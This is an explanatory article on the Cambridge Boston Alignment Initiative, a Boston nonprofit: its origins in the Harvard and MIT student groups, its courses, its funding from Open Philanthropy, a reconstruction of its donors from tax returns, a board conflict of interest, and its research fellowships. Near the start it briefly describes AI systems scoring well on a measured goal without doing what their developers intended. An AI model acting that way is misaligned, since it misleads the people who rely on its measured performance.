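# The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative: student groups, grants and research fellowships

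## The Harvard and MIT student groups and the founding of CBAI, 2022 to early 2023

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that helps students and early-career researchers enter AI safety research and policy. Four people founded it in late 2022, at the end of a term in which student groups at Harvard and MIT grew very quickly. CBAI became the legal and financial home of those groups, and since 2025 it has also run paid research fellowships open to people from elsewhere.

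AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is hard because developers usually train a system on something they can measure, such as the approval of human raters, and a system can score well on the measure without doing what they intended. The MIT student group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), devotes a unit of its introductory course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), to this gap between intended and measured goals. Most of CBAI's work is field-building, which means spending on people and institutions (courses, offices, fellowships) so that more researchers enter a field.

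### The first reading group

Alexander "Xander" Davies, a Harvard undergraduate, started the first of the student groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), in spring 2022. It later changed its name to the AI Safety Student Team. According to *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*, a March 2023 article by Nyandoro in the student newspaper, Davies had met arguments about the dangers of powerful AI while doing machine-learning research and wanted to create "the intellectual community around AI safety research that I wish I'd had".

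*Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, which Davies wrote about three months after the team started, gives much of the credit for that start to a full semester of earlier outreach on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe). Organisers had handed out copies of *The Precipice*, a book on the subject, and held reading groups and weekly dinners. Davies then individually emailed people who had shown an interest in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. They met for two hours on Monday evenings, with dinner, and spent about half of the time reading in silence.

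The group admitted only applicants who were considering a career in alignment. By the time of the announcement it had more than 15 active members, and Davies wrote that nearly all of them were seriously considering such careers. Because the group selected for this interest, the figure is weak evidence of how many people the meetings persuaded. Davies valued the requirement because it meant everyone in the room took the topic seriously, and advised other universities to adopt it even if they began with about five people.

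HAIST presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and limited general discussion of existential risk. Davies saw a danger that teaching able students about AI in this way might also produce people who build harmful systems, or who bring powerful AI closer before anyone knows how to make it safe. The announcement included a promise to work on reducing this risk. The worry came up again when the groups began teaching on a larger scale.

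MAIA's founding is harder to date because its website gives only the year 2022. It was probably founded that autumn, since the organisers describe a single group of Harvard and MIT students at the start of the term and two organisations at the end. Kaivalya Hariharan, who graduated from MIT in 2024, claims to be MAIA's founder in a short biography reproduced in Zero G Talent's *Kaivalya Hariharan*, but the organisers' accounts from 2022 do not name a founder.

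### The autumn 2022 expansion

Davies had planned to spend the autumn on an introductory course, training in machine-learning engineering and small research projects, but the course took up most of the term. In December 2022 organisers of the two groups published a long and fairly self-critical account of their work. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* is also the main source for the numbers.

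Over three months, one weekly reading group of about 15 students became two organisations. Their introductory "fellowship" (in effect a course, with no stipend mentioned) drew over 230 applicants. About 130 people enrolled, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote. Those who stayed included undergraduates, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics and computer science. Two smaller groups on AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions should handle AI, kept 14 of their 15 participants. A commenter from Stanford suspected that most of those 15 already cared about the subject, and that a larger intake would lose a greater share of its participants.

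Organisers relied heavily on personal connections to recruit. They advertised on the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked well-connected students to directly message friends from the same courses and problem-set groups. They again emphasised technical interest over moral importance.

The 130 participants met in 13 weekly groups of about ten. The organisers took their syllabus from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) Ngo's version had seven weekly 90-minute meetings with reading at home, while the Harvard and MIT version had ten two-hour meetings and no homework. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, which presents the eight-meeting version that the organisers later released, describes a typical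 session in which everybody reads a text and the group discusses it before moving on to the next. Slow readers took about one and a half times as long as fast ones, so facilitators printed extra texts for those who finished early. They also had to cut discussions short when time for the remaining texts ran low.

The organisers preferred this to take-home reading, which HAIST had tried in the spring. People seemed to understand the texts better when they did not rush through them beforehand, and they could ask questions as soon as they were confused. If a reading went badly with the groups that met early in the week, the organisers replaced it for the later groups. They sometimes assigned different readings to different groups to compare the texts.

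All but one of the facilitators had done research on the topic of their group. Most were doctoral students, and some were full-time researchers. The organisers thought this improved the teaching and made the programme more credible. But the bar for facilitators was so high that most ordinary members could not meet it, and so could not take part by teaching newcomers, a drawback mentioned only in the discussion beneath the *Update*.

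HAIST's participants rated the course 8.6 out of 10. Their average rating of how far they were considering a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 before the course to 7.4 after it. The organisers warned that selection explained part of this rise, and the response and dropout rates in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* suggest that it could explain much of it. About 45% of participants answered the first survey and about 65% the second, while around 40% dropped out during the course. If the 65% counts only people who stayed, the second average covers about 39 of every 100 people who began, and these are the people most likely to have enjoyed the course.

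Outside the course, a research programme that began in late October paired 20 undergraduate and graduate students with mentors in AI safety and governance. One organiser guessed in the comments that it had six to ten projects with one to three students on each, and that almost none of the students had done research before. The organiser thought the programme's value lay mostly in training, and had told students that some of the projects were unlikely to be useful for alignment. It had published no results by December, about five weeks after it began.

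The groups also held two retreats, attended by a total of 85 different people. Keen newcomers spent time with facilitators, mentors and guests from organisations that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an alignment research group in Berkeley. The organisers judged the retreats "unusually impactful" because several participants at each one said afterwards that they were much more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. The organisers did not say how many, and statements made just after a retreat are weak evidence of later career choices.

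### What went wrong

Dropout was higher at MIT than at Harvard. The organisers gave no separate figure for MIT, but it was probably above 54%, because the two accounts put the loss at about 40% of participants for HAIST and about 54% for the two groups together. The organisers' *Update* offers several possible reasons: MAIA started later, had no office, attracted fewer sets of friends, and perhaps faced a particular dislike of reading groups at MIT. Nearly all HAIST meetings took place in the group's own office near other student life, while MAIA moved between classrooms, and the organisers thought the lack of an office had hurt MAIA substantially. That is plausible, but MIT differed from Harvard in all of these ways at once, so the comparison cannot show how much the office mattered. The Stanford commenter wondered whether ten people to a group was too many, which would apply to both universities.

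Another complaint was that too much of the effort had gone into beginners. Members who already knew the basics had little beyond weekly meetings and end-of-term retreats, and at MIT even the advanced meetings began late. Most full members were too busy for the research programme. In the introductory course, many participants liked the material on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained AI model) best, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left.

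The organisers wanted to move that technical material earlier in the course. One of them argued in the comments for leaving it where it was, because a course on AI attracts people who are excited about the technology but care little about safety. If the first weeks are about safety, those people can leave before anyone spends effort teaching them technical skills. On this view, some of the dropout was desirable. The published figures do not separate people who lost interest in safety from people who found the early readings dull, so they do not show which approach would have been better.

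More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on the groups, and several worked close to full time. Even so, they wrote, people often did not know who was doing what.

### The founding of CBAI

Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin, Xander Davies and Alexandra Bates announced CBAI on 2 December 2022. They said they wanted more talented researchers working to reduce risks from AI, and aimed to achieve this by supporting research, outreach and infrastructure for alignment and governance around Boston. They believed that undergraduates and graduate students could start doing valuable work quickly.

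The founders chose Boston partly because the local alignment community had just grown fast in a few months. They thought the area particularly important for building a strong community of students and researchers. They also saw gaps in office space, advanced programmes, research, community events, and internships and jobs.

The first three of those closely match the autumn's failures: MAIA had no office, experienced members had too little to do, and the research programme had begun too late. Internships and jobs were not on the groups' own list of mistakes, although the organisers had said they wanted more for students to do over the winter and summer breaks. The resemblance is unsurprising, since Jeyapragasan, Levin and Davies had all helped to run the autumn's activities. CBAI was largely their attempt to provide permanent staff for work that students had been doing between classes.

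In its hiring call, CBAI sought full-time generalists who might become a co-director, a technical director or programme lead, an operations director or an operations associate, depending on the person. The founders promised an answer by the end of the year to anyone who applied by 14 December.

### The January 2023 bootcamp

CBAI's first large project, a winter bootcamp which it ran with the student groups, was already under way when the founders announced the organisation. The short, full-time course taught machine-learning programming to students who were interested in AI safety but had little experience of machine learning. It provided the engineering training that the groups had planned for the autumn and then neglected.

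The curriculum came from the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research had run in January and August 2022 to teach the skills it considered most relevant to alignment research. The original call, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, invited about 20 people for three weeks of teaching by engineers from alignment organisations. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the course with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. In the third week, participants set up their own environment for training transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, then trained the models, applied them to various tasks and analysed the results. They could spend an optional fourth week on their own projects.

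CBAI ran its version of the bootcamp in Boston and Berkeley early in 2023, as *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* confirms. *Apply for the ML Winter Camp in Cambridge, UK [2-10 Jan]*, a notice for a separate camp in England, directed applicants from the United States and Canada to CBAI's course. Open Philanthropy, CBAI's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, helped pay for the bootcamps.

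There was a reasonable case for starting with a bootcamp. The organiser who had been frank about the research projects also advised a new group at another university to teach machine-learning skills if it lacked experienced mentors, because this was almost as valuable as a research programme and much easier to do well. The organiser added that poor mentoring could put students off the field. But the old objection applied most strongly to bootcamps, since a person who can train a transformer can do so for any employer. Asking for a prior interest in safety was at best a partial safeguard.

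Policy was a smaller part of the programme. In February 2023 HAIST and MAIA, with CBAI's support, invited applications for a workshop on AI governance over a long weekend in Arlington, near Washington. *Apply to HAIST/MAIA's AI Governance Workshop in DC* promised meetings with people working in technology policy and national security, and a role-playing exercise about an AI crisis. The workshop was open to students and young professionals from anywhere who already knew the subject. Harvard and MIT students without that background could come if they first attended three two-hour reading sessions. By March, Nyandoro reported, HAIST had 35 members from the two universities and about 50 other students in its fellowship, and its research included detecting anomalous behaviour in AI systems.

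All of this happened before CBAI had its present legal status. Holdings' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, a profile in a nonprofit directory, dates the Internal Revenue Service ruling that recognised CBAI as a tax-exempt public charity to November 2023, eleven months after the launch. The profile also lists CBAI as "active since November 2023", but its work began before then. MAIA now calls CBAI its parent organisation, though both student groups predate CBAI.

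## Grants, offices and fiscal sponsorship, 2023 to 2026

CBAI is the fiscal sponsor of both student groups, meaning it is a registered charity that receives and manages money for groups without their own charitable status. AISST particularly needed a sponsor. Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) reported that a "philanthropic donor" paid for the group's office and operations, and that it was still not an officially recognised student organisation two years after its founding. MIT recognises MAIA, but the grants for MAIA's office and running costs also go to CBAI.

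Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program* describes CBAI as a "Model A" sponsor, which means that the student group is legally a project of the sponsoring charity. The charity owns the money, signs the contracts, employs any paid staff and is liable if something goes wrong. In other forms of sponsorship, the charity makes a grant to a separate organisation, which spends the money itself. CBAI does not specialise in sponsorship, but it considers requests from other programmes that share its aims.

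For example, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $143,751 to CBAI to rent an office for MAIA. Under Model A, CBAI receives the money, takes on the lease and lets the students use the office. It includes the income and the rent in its Form 990, the annual return in which a US charity reports its income, spending, officers and pay. The students do not have to sign a commercial lease or handle a six-figure sum, and the donor gives to a charity instead of to individuals.

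Open Philanthropy "recommended" its grants because it chose the recipients while other bodies paid. Much of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The first grants came before CBAI's charity ruling in November 2023. That is not necessarily irregular, since such a ruling normally takes effect from the date the organisation was formed, provided the organisation applied in time.

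### The grants

Open Philanthropy made at least 13 awards to CBAI between January 2023 and mid-2025. The dates of some awards come from Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* and related pages, or from Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, which reproduces entries from Open Philanthropy's grants database. Dates marked "probably" are inferred, mostly from remarks on one grant's page about earlier support.

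| Date | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 | Bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge, and a student research programme (two grants) | Longterm Wiki |
| Probably 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and courses, including support for both student groups | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably 2023 | $143,751 | Rent for MAIA's office | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably March 2023 | $151,678 | Lease of HAIST's office | Open Philanthropy |
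| Probably 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably August 2023 | $38,220 | Workshop for organisers of university AI groups | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably December 2023 | $66,950 | Second organisers' workshop | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's office and operating costs | Good Ventures |
| Probably 2024 | $78,000 | Third organisers' workshop | Open Philanthropy |
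| Probably 2024 | $42,807 | Cybersecurity bootcamp | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of AISST and MAIA | Good Ventures |
| Probably 2025 | $350,000 | Summer research fellowship | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $140,000 | Conference on artificial general intelligence | Longterm Wiki |

The awards total $4,016,246. About $2.63 million (65%) was for the offices and running costs of the two student groups. Their actual share was somewhat higher, because the $387,741 award also supported them. For its first two years, CBAI therefore served mainly to fund AISST and MAIA. The fellowship that later became its best-known programme received less than a tenth of the total.

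The most recent dated award is from May 2025, but MAIA still names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as its source of funding.

### What the groups do with the money

In 2022 the organisers blamed some of MAIA's difficulties on its lack of an office. MAIA and AISST now both have offices, which members can use at any hour. In March 2024, Harvard Magazine described AISST's office as a large, sunny space above the corner of Church and Brattle Streets in Harvard Square, with a conference room and a floor-to-ceiling whiteboard. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists CBAI's address as 66 Church Street, so CBAI and AISST are probably neighbours or share a building. CBAI has also advertised a workspace shared with both groups as a benefit of its fellowship.

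The introductory course is still the main way into either group. MAIA's version now lasts eight weeks, down from ten in autumn 2022. According to MAIA's *Get Involved*, sections of about ten people meet in the office for two hours a week, with two facilitators, dinner and no homework. The syllabus has changed more than the length, and now covers the direction of AI development, evidence of misaligned behaviour in real systems, technical approaches, policy and careers. A smaller online version runs in the summer. Anyone can apply, though MIT students have priority, and the autumn 2026 course began in the last week of September.

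AISST offers two eight-week courses, one technical and one on policy. For the technical course, the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, AISST expects applicants to know the basic concepts of machine learning, which MAIA does not require. Many participants in the policy course have backgrounds in law, public policy or political science. That course also serves MIT students, so MAIA does not need to run its own. Each course has had more than 100 applicants, and AISST has accepted about half.

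People who finish a course can apply to join AISST. The group says it has about 95 members from Harvard College and five graduate schools, including law, government and business. It had 35 members in March 2023 and about 60 a year later. Members meet weekly to discuss alignment research and policy proposals, and researchers and professors often visit to answer questions.

MAIA's numbers are larger but harder to interpret. MAIA claims more than 300 active members and more than 1,300 people on its Slack workspace, and it gives members free computing power for experiments. People in the Boston area from outside MIT can join, including independent researchers, but applicants must have finished the introductory course or done equivalent work. The two groups probably count members differently, so these figures are not good evidence that MAIA is three times as active as AISST.

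The tone has also changed since 2022, when the organisers kept talk of catastrophe to a minimum. MAIA now introduces itself as "an MIT club for people worried about human extinction due to AI". The physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent critic of the race to build more powerful AI, is its faculty adviser.

### Workshops and the 2025 conference

The retreats that the organisers thought effective in 2022 have become a regular programme. CBAI's 2026 job advertisement, *Workshops and Events Lead*, describes five weekend workshops per academic year in Essex, a coastal town north of Boston, each with about 40 participants and ten guests. CBAI wanted the new employee to expand the programme to eight workshops a year with the student groups, which would raise the annual number of participant places from about 200 to 320.

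One such weekend took place in April 2025. *News*, published by CAIAC, the AI safety group at Columbia University, lists speakers from Northeastern University, the University of Texas at Austin, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Students came from Columbia, Boston University and Georgia Tech as well as Harvard and MIT. Less than two weeks later, AISST and MAIA held a social event that also drew students from Brown and Tufts. By then the groups were using their budgets to bring together people from outside their own universities.

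The three multi-day workshops for organisers of university AI groups had the same purpose. Open Philanthropy paid $183,170 for them, about 5% of the money it awarded to CBAI. This was a comparatively cheap way to pass on what HAIST and MAIA had learned, if the lessons suited campuses without a Harvard Square office. The grant descriptions include no attendance figures or results, so the value of the workshops is hard to judge.

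CBAI's most ambitious event grant, dated May 2025, was $140,000 for a conference on artificial general intelligence, with three days of discussion among researchers, public intellectuals and policymakers. AISST members were to run the conference with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The grant was nearly twice the largest one for an organisers' workshop.

The grant is good evidence that AISST and the centre planned the conference, but it is not evidence of how the conference went. In its review of 2025, the Berkman Klein Center described an interpretability workshop, a speaker series on AI and a June retreat with an association of privacy professionals, but did not mention the conference.

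Their wider collaboration is easier to confirm. The Berkman Klein Center's *Student Leaders In AI* lists joint speaker series on AI governance in autumn 2024 and spring 2025. Its *Get Involved @ BKC* (2025) included AISST among the centre's opportunities for students in 2025–26. In April 2026, AISST and a law students' association co-sponsored a series that included Harvard Law School's *AI Policy at the Frontier*, a lunchtime event with one speaker who worked on state AI legislation and another who studied the long-term effects of rapid AI progress. AISST, which lacked official student status in 2024, had by then gained a respectable place in the university's public discussion of AI.

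### Tracing the donors through the tax returns

CBAI's revenue was $1,497,763 in 2023 and $1,968,408 in 2024, according to Form 990 figures collected by Grantable, an online directory of charities and grantmakers. CBAI spent about $1.1 million each year. Its support looks broader in the directory's list of donors than in the table of grants. The largest donor listed is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $2,399,420 in two gifts, followed by the Open Philanthropy Action Fund with $975,986 and Good Ventures with $151,678.

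Community foundations manage donor-advised funds. A donor pays money into a fund, usually takes a tax deduction immediately, and later recommends charities to receive the money. The foundation makes the payment, so its name appears in the tax records instead of the donor's. The stated purpose of both gifts to CBAI was "Sciences".

The amounts reveal more. In 2023 the foundation gave $550,000, the same as Open Philanthropy's award for the Harvard group. Two round numbers can agree by accident, so this alone would prove little. But the 2024 gift was $1,849,420, and three of Open Philanthropy's awards add up to exactly that:

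$612,470 + $66,950 + $1,170,000 = $1,849,420

The first two are MAIA's operating grant and the second organisers' workshop, and the third is the joint grant to both groups. Thirteen awards can form 286 sets of three, with totals spread over about two million dollars, so the chance that one of them would match an unrelated gift to the dollar is well below one in a thousand. The timing also fits, since an award made in December 2023 could easily reach CBAI in the new year. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation therefore almost certainly passed on money from the same funder.

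The 2023 accounts support this conclusion. Grantable lists gifts worth $1,345,986 for that year. It dates the $151,678 gift from Good Ventures to 2024, but that amount exactly matches the grant for HAIST's office, which Open Philanthropy probably made in March 2023. With that gift included, the 2023 total is $1,497,664, which is $99 less than CBAI's total revenue for the year. CBAI therefore probably received the Good Ventures money in 2023, and almost nothing from donors Grantable doesn't list.

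The 2024 figures are less consistent. The directory lists $180,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund for a cybersecurity bootcamp, but Open Philanthropy's own figure was $42,807. With the community foundation's gift, the larger sum would bring donations to $2,029,420, about $61,000 more than CBAI's total revenue. CBAI may have received only part of the money that year, or returned some of it.

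If the community foundation's entire gift counted as 2024 revenue, $118,988 remains for everything else. That is close to the $120,807 in published awards for the cybersecurity bootcamp and the third organisers' workshop, but it does not explain where the figure of $180,000 came from. The mismatch for 2023 is smaller. The directory's entries for the alignment bootcamps and research programme total $319,600, while the corresponding award was $284,629. CBAI also made two grants of its own, apparently in 2023, but the directory does not name the recipients.

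None of these discrepancies changes the overall result much. Even without the disputed $180,000, about 97% of CBAI's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from Open Philanthropy's affiliates or from gifts that match its awards.

CBAI's assets rose from $374,343 to $1,361,474 during 2024, enough to last almost 15 months at its rate of spending at the time. Most of the increase probably came from the $1.17 million grant awarded that October, and CBAI could not freely spend money intended for the student groups on other things.

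### Dependence on one funder

Other donors can easily give to CBAI through its Every.org page, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. CBAI also has an account on the funding platform Manifund, but its page there, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, shows a balance of zero. The financial accounts for 2023 and 2024 show no second major donor. If the main funder lost interest, CBAI would lose most of its income and both student groups could lose their offices.

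Open Philanthropy closed its funding programme for university groups and transferred most AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building nonprofit that it thought well placed to support them. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* describes the replacement, which combines money with mentoring for organisers. AISST and MAIA seem to be exceptions, since MAIA still names Coefficient Giving as its funder. Having their own sponsor may have made them easier to fund directly.

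CBAI nevertheless announced in the 2026 job advertisement that it would double the size of its fellowship and quadruple its staff. This expansion makes the dependence more serious, because salaries and leases are harder to cut quickly than workshops if a grant falls through.

### The board and Trevor Levin

CBAI spent little on its officers in 2024. Grantable lists Kuhan Jeyapragasan (president), Trevor Levin (secretary) and Sam Marks (board member) as unpaid and working one hour a week each. Only the two successive treasurers were paid. Annie Barnett received $38,440 for full-time work until June, and Carson Ezell received $8,143 for about five hours a week after that.

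Levin's position is the most delicate, because he also worked for Open Philanthropy, the main funder. Open Philanthropy's *Trevor Levin* gives June 2023 as the month he joined. He was therefore on CBAI's board in the same year his employer recommended $1.17 million for its student groups. At least $2.4 million of the awards in the table came after he was hired, though he may not have been on the board for all of that time.

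This is less of a concern because CBAI paid Levin no salary and the earliest grants came before he changed jobs. Coefficient Giving's *Trevor Levin* lists him on the AI governance and policy team, where he has worked on grants and strategy for US AI policy. The awards to CBAI came from a different team, which funds efforts to bring people into work on global catastrophic risks. But being on another team is not a formal recusal, and colleagues may find it awkward to turn down an organisation that one of them founded and still helps to govern.

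Disclosure would have been a simple remedy. Levin's biography at Coefficient Giving lists CBAI as a previous role but omits the board seat, and Good Ventures' description of the October 2024 grant does not mention the connection. Neither mentions a recusal. An outsider reading about the grant would not have learned of the link, though this does not show that Levin influenced any decision.

### Criticism of donor-funded student groups

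The broader complaint is that wealthy donors have used their money to shape what students worry about. In July 2023 the Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's article "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse", whose subheading described a "billionaire-backed movement" that was recruiting students. Lizka (2023), in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, noted that the main example was Stanford and that the article also discussed the funding of university groups and fellowships. Tiku reported that student leaders could receive as much as $80,000 a year and groups up to $100,000 for expenses. Tiku also raised the objection that AI safety distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased algorithms.

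An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the funder had spent nearly half a billion dollars on AI over eight years, less than 5% of it on student activities. The $80,000 was a full-time rate for someone who took a year off to organise in an expensive city, and most grants to organisers were much smaller. Nearly all groups had budgets far below $100,000. The employee cited as typical one group whose food, books, software and annual retreat cost about $7,500. On distraction, the employee said that both kinds of harm arise partly because developers struggle to make AI systems behave as intended, so some of the same safeguards could help with both.

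That answer is fair for most campuses, but it does not describe Harvard and MIT. The December 2023 grant for MAIA's office and operating costs was about 80 times the typical budget in the reply, though it may have covered more than one year. Students there could study AI safety over free dinners, work in a well-equipped office, and meet researchers from leading AI companies at weekend retreats. Few other causes could offer undergraduates anything comparable. The size of the groups is therefore a poor measure of how persuasive students find the arguments for AI safety, although the money does not make those arguments any weaker.

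## Research fellowships and technical courses, 2025 to 2026

CBAI mainly funded the two student groups until 2025, when it started its own research fellowship. The groups have also called their part-time courses fellowships, but CBAI's program is full time and lasts about two months. Fellows work in Harvard Square and receive a stipend, a mentor and help with housing. They don't need a connection to Harvard or MIT.

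Most student group members were too busy for the autumn 2022 research programme. Paying people to do research full time removes that problem and also provides the kind of internship CBAI's founders thought Boston lacked.

CBAI has also changed how it describes itself. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Manager, AI Safety*, it calls itself a "nonprofit research organization" that produces original research and runs fellowships to speed up the work of others. The advertisement does not mention the student groups.

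### How a fellowship works

Applicants can first look through a list of mentors, who state the qualifications they want and the projects that interest them. *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes four stages of selection for the summer 2026 round. Applicants filled in a general form, then had a 15-minute interview with CBAI. Some mentors then set a question or a test task, and applicants for technical projects took a coding test. The final stage was an interview with the mentor.

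In the spring 2026 round, the tests came before CBAI's interview. The later order, with the interview first, probably wastes less of candidates' time, since those CBAI turns down after 15 minutes don't have to take a test.

Mentors give each fellow one or two hours a week, or 9 to 18 hours over a nine-week programme. That is not much for someone new to research, so CBAI also employs research managers, who meet fellows regularly and keep their projects moving. They might help a fellow debug an experiment, find earlier work on a question or plan a data analysis. They also discuss the project's goals with the mentor and help choose the fellows.

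CBAI told candidates for the research manager job that mentors and fellows set the direction of the research. It also warned that the job would disappoint anyone who mainly wanted to build a publication record, although a manager who contributes enough to a paper can become a co-author. In the job advertisement, CBAI defines success as fellows publishing papers, getting positions at top laboratories or advancing in their careers. These outcomes are easy to count, but they only indirectly measure whether the research makes AI safer.

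For spring 2026, CBAI promised one research manager for technical projects and one for governance. Splitting the 15 fellows evenly would have given each manager seven or eight. Claudio Mayrink Verdun, who has done this work, also leads technical development at AISST and teaches at MAIA, according to Verdun's *mentorship*. The fellowship and the student groups therefore share some expertise as well as workspace.

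CBAI provided each fellow in the two 2026 rounds with up to $10,000 of computing, as credits for commercial AI models and rented time on GPUs, the chips used to train and run such models. In the spring round, it expected fellows with mentors in the Cambridge area to spend at least one day a week in their mentor's laboratory.

The rest of the programme is mostly workshops and talks by visiting researchers. CBAI's *Research Program Associate, AI Safety* also mentions reading groups and series of short talks. Its *Fellowship Operations Associate* lists a poster day for the whole cohort among the events the new employee would organise. Research managers prepare a weekly briefing on developments in the field.

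Fellows may finish with a research paper, a blog post or a demonstration, and CBAI offers help with presenting the work at conferences. Extensions are an important part of the design because nine or ten weeks is a short time to learn a subject, run experiments and write a paper. According to CBAI, about half of the first cohort received funding for another one to four months. For summer 2026 the maximum was six months. An extension of that length would last almost three times as long as the original fellowship, making the fellowship in effect a trial period.

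### Mentors and research areas

For summer 2025, CBAI listed mentors affiliated with ten institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. The spring 2026 list was shorter and included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington.

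By summer 2026 the list named local universities, the Institute for Progress, the research organisation RAND, and AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies. It no longer named any AI company, but it ended with "and others", so some company researchers may still have been mentors.

The subjects also became more varied. The spring call divided the work simply into technical research and governance, while summer 2026 had four tracks:

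- **Technical AI safety** included interpretability, the safety of systems in which several AI agents interact, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification. Fellows could also study scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI on tasks that are too difficult for them to check directly.
- **AI governance** covered regulation, international coordination and the institutions that might manage risks from powerful AI.
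- **Technical governance** dealt with policy questions that need technical knowledge, such as how to test models, write standards or control access to computing power.
- **Economics of transformative AI** covered the effects of advanced AI on growth, productivity and jobs, as well as questions about industrial policy and the concentration of markets.

These tracks suit the laboratories nearby. Ogar lists the Bau Lab at Northeastern, Max Tegmark's laboratory and the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, and a Harvard group that studies natural and artificial intelligence. MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics and technical foundations of progress in computing, is an obvious partner for the fourth track. In summer 2025, some fellows had already held joint places with FutureTech or the Berkman Klein Center, which let them use offices at MIT or Harvard.

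### Three rounds compared

The terms became more generous between 2025 and summer 2026, though not at every step.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two months | 2 February to 10 April | 8 June to 10 August |
| Places advertised | Up to 15 | Up to 15 | 30 |
| Stipend | $8,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Stipend per week | About $920 | $800 | About $1,110 |
| Housing | Provided, or up to $2,500 a month | Provided | Provided for fellows from outside Cambridge |
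| Computing | Provided, no amount given | Up to $10,000 each | Up to $10,000 each |
| Maximum extension | Four months received | Four months | Six months |
| US work permit | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
| Application deadline | 18 May | 14 December 2025 | 12 April |

AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* lists 30 places for summer 2026. The calls for applications give the number of places offered, but not how many people applied or took part. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites an estimate that selective full-time programmes in the field accept 3% to 10% of applicants. At those rates, 30 places would mean 300 to 1,000 applications, though CBAI may have been more or less selective.

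CBAI requires fellows to have permission to work in the United States and does not sponsor visas, which limits how widely it can recruit. Foreign students at US universities can take part if they have work permission through Optional Practical Training or Curricular Practical Training, but applicants abroad without such permission cannot. MATS, the largest fellowship of this kind, sponsors visas. It also pays $1,250 a week and provides $2,000 a week of computing, for 12 weeks. CBAI's summer 2026 stipend was about 11% lower per week, and its maximum for computing was a little over half that of MATS.

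The spring dates probably affected who applied. A full-time programme from February to April falls in the middle of term, so it would have been easier for recent graduates and researchers between positions to attend than for undergraduates, who can easily come in the summer. Successful applicants also had little time to make arrangements, since the spring deadline was seven weeks before the start. When a commenter said that three days was too little time to refer people to the spring call, CBAI replied that it would very probably extend the deadline by a few days.

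### What summer 2025 might have cost

Open Philanthropy's $350,000 grant for a summer research fellowship makes a rough calculation possible. If CBAI filled all 15 places in 2025 and paid the maximum for housing, the two main payments to fellows would have been:

15 × $8,000 = $120,000 in stipends

15 × $2,500 × 2 months = $75,000 in housing

Stipends and housing together come to an estimated $195,000 at most, which leaves at least $155,000 of the grant for staff, meals, computing and other expenses. The estimate is not from CBAI's budget, and the total would be lower with fewer fellows or cheaper rooms.

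Managers' salaries and fellowship extensions could have used up the remainder. In 2026, CBAI advertised a salary of $100,000 to $145,000 for a research manager. Two managers at those rates would cost between $50,000 and $72,500 for three months, before benefits. If seven fellows had continued at the summer stipend rate of $4,000 a month, extensions would have cost $28,000 for one month each or $112,000 for four. The higher estimates for managers and extensions total more than $155,000, so CBAI either spent less than these estimates or had other money for the fellowship.

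CBAI committed much more money to summer 2026. Thirty stipends of $10,000 come to $300,000, and the computing allowance could add another $300,000. Few fellows studying regulation would need $10,000 of GPU time, so the total was probably well below $600,000. The stipends alone equal more than a quarter of CBAI's total spending in 2024.

### CAMBRIA

CBAI has also returned to teaching technical skills, which it first did with its bootcamps in early 2023. Its CAMBRIA course is a three-week programme in Cambridge for about 20 people. It uses a shortened version of the curriculum from the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a London programme that trains engineers for alignment work. ARENA makes its materials public, so other organisations can teach them without writing their own course.

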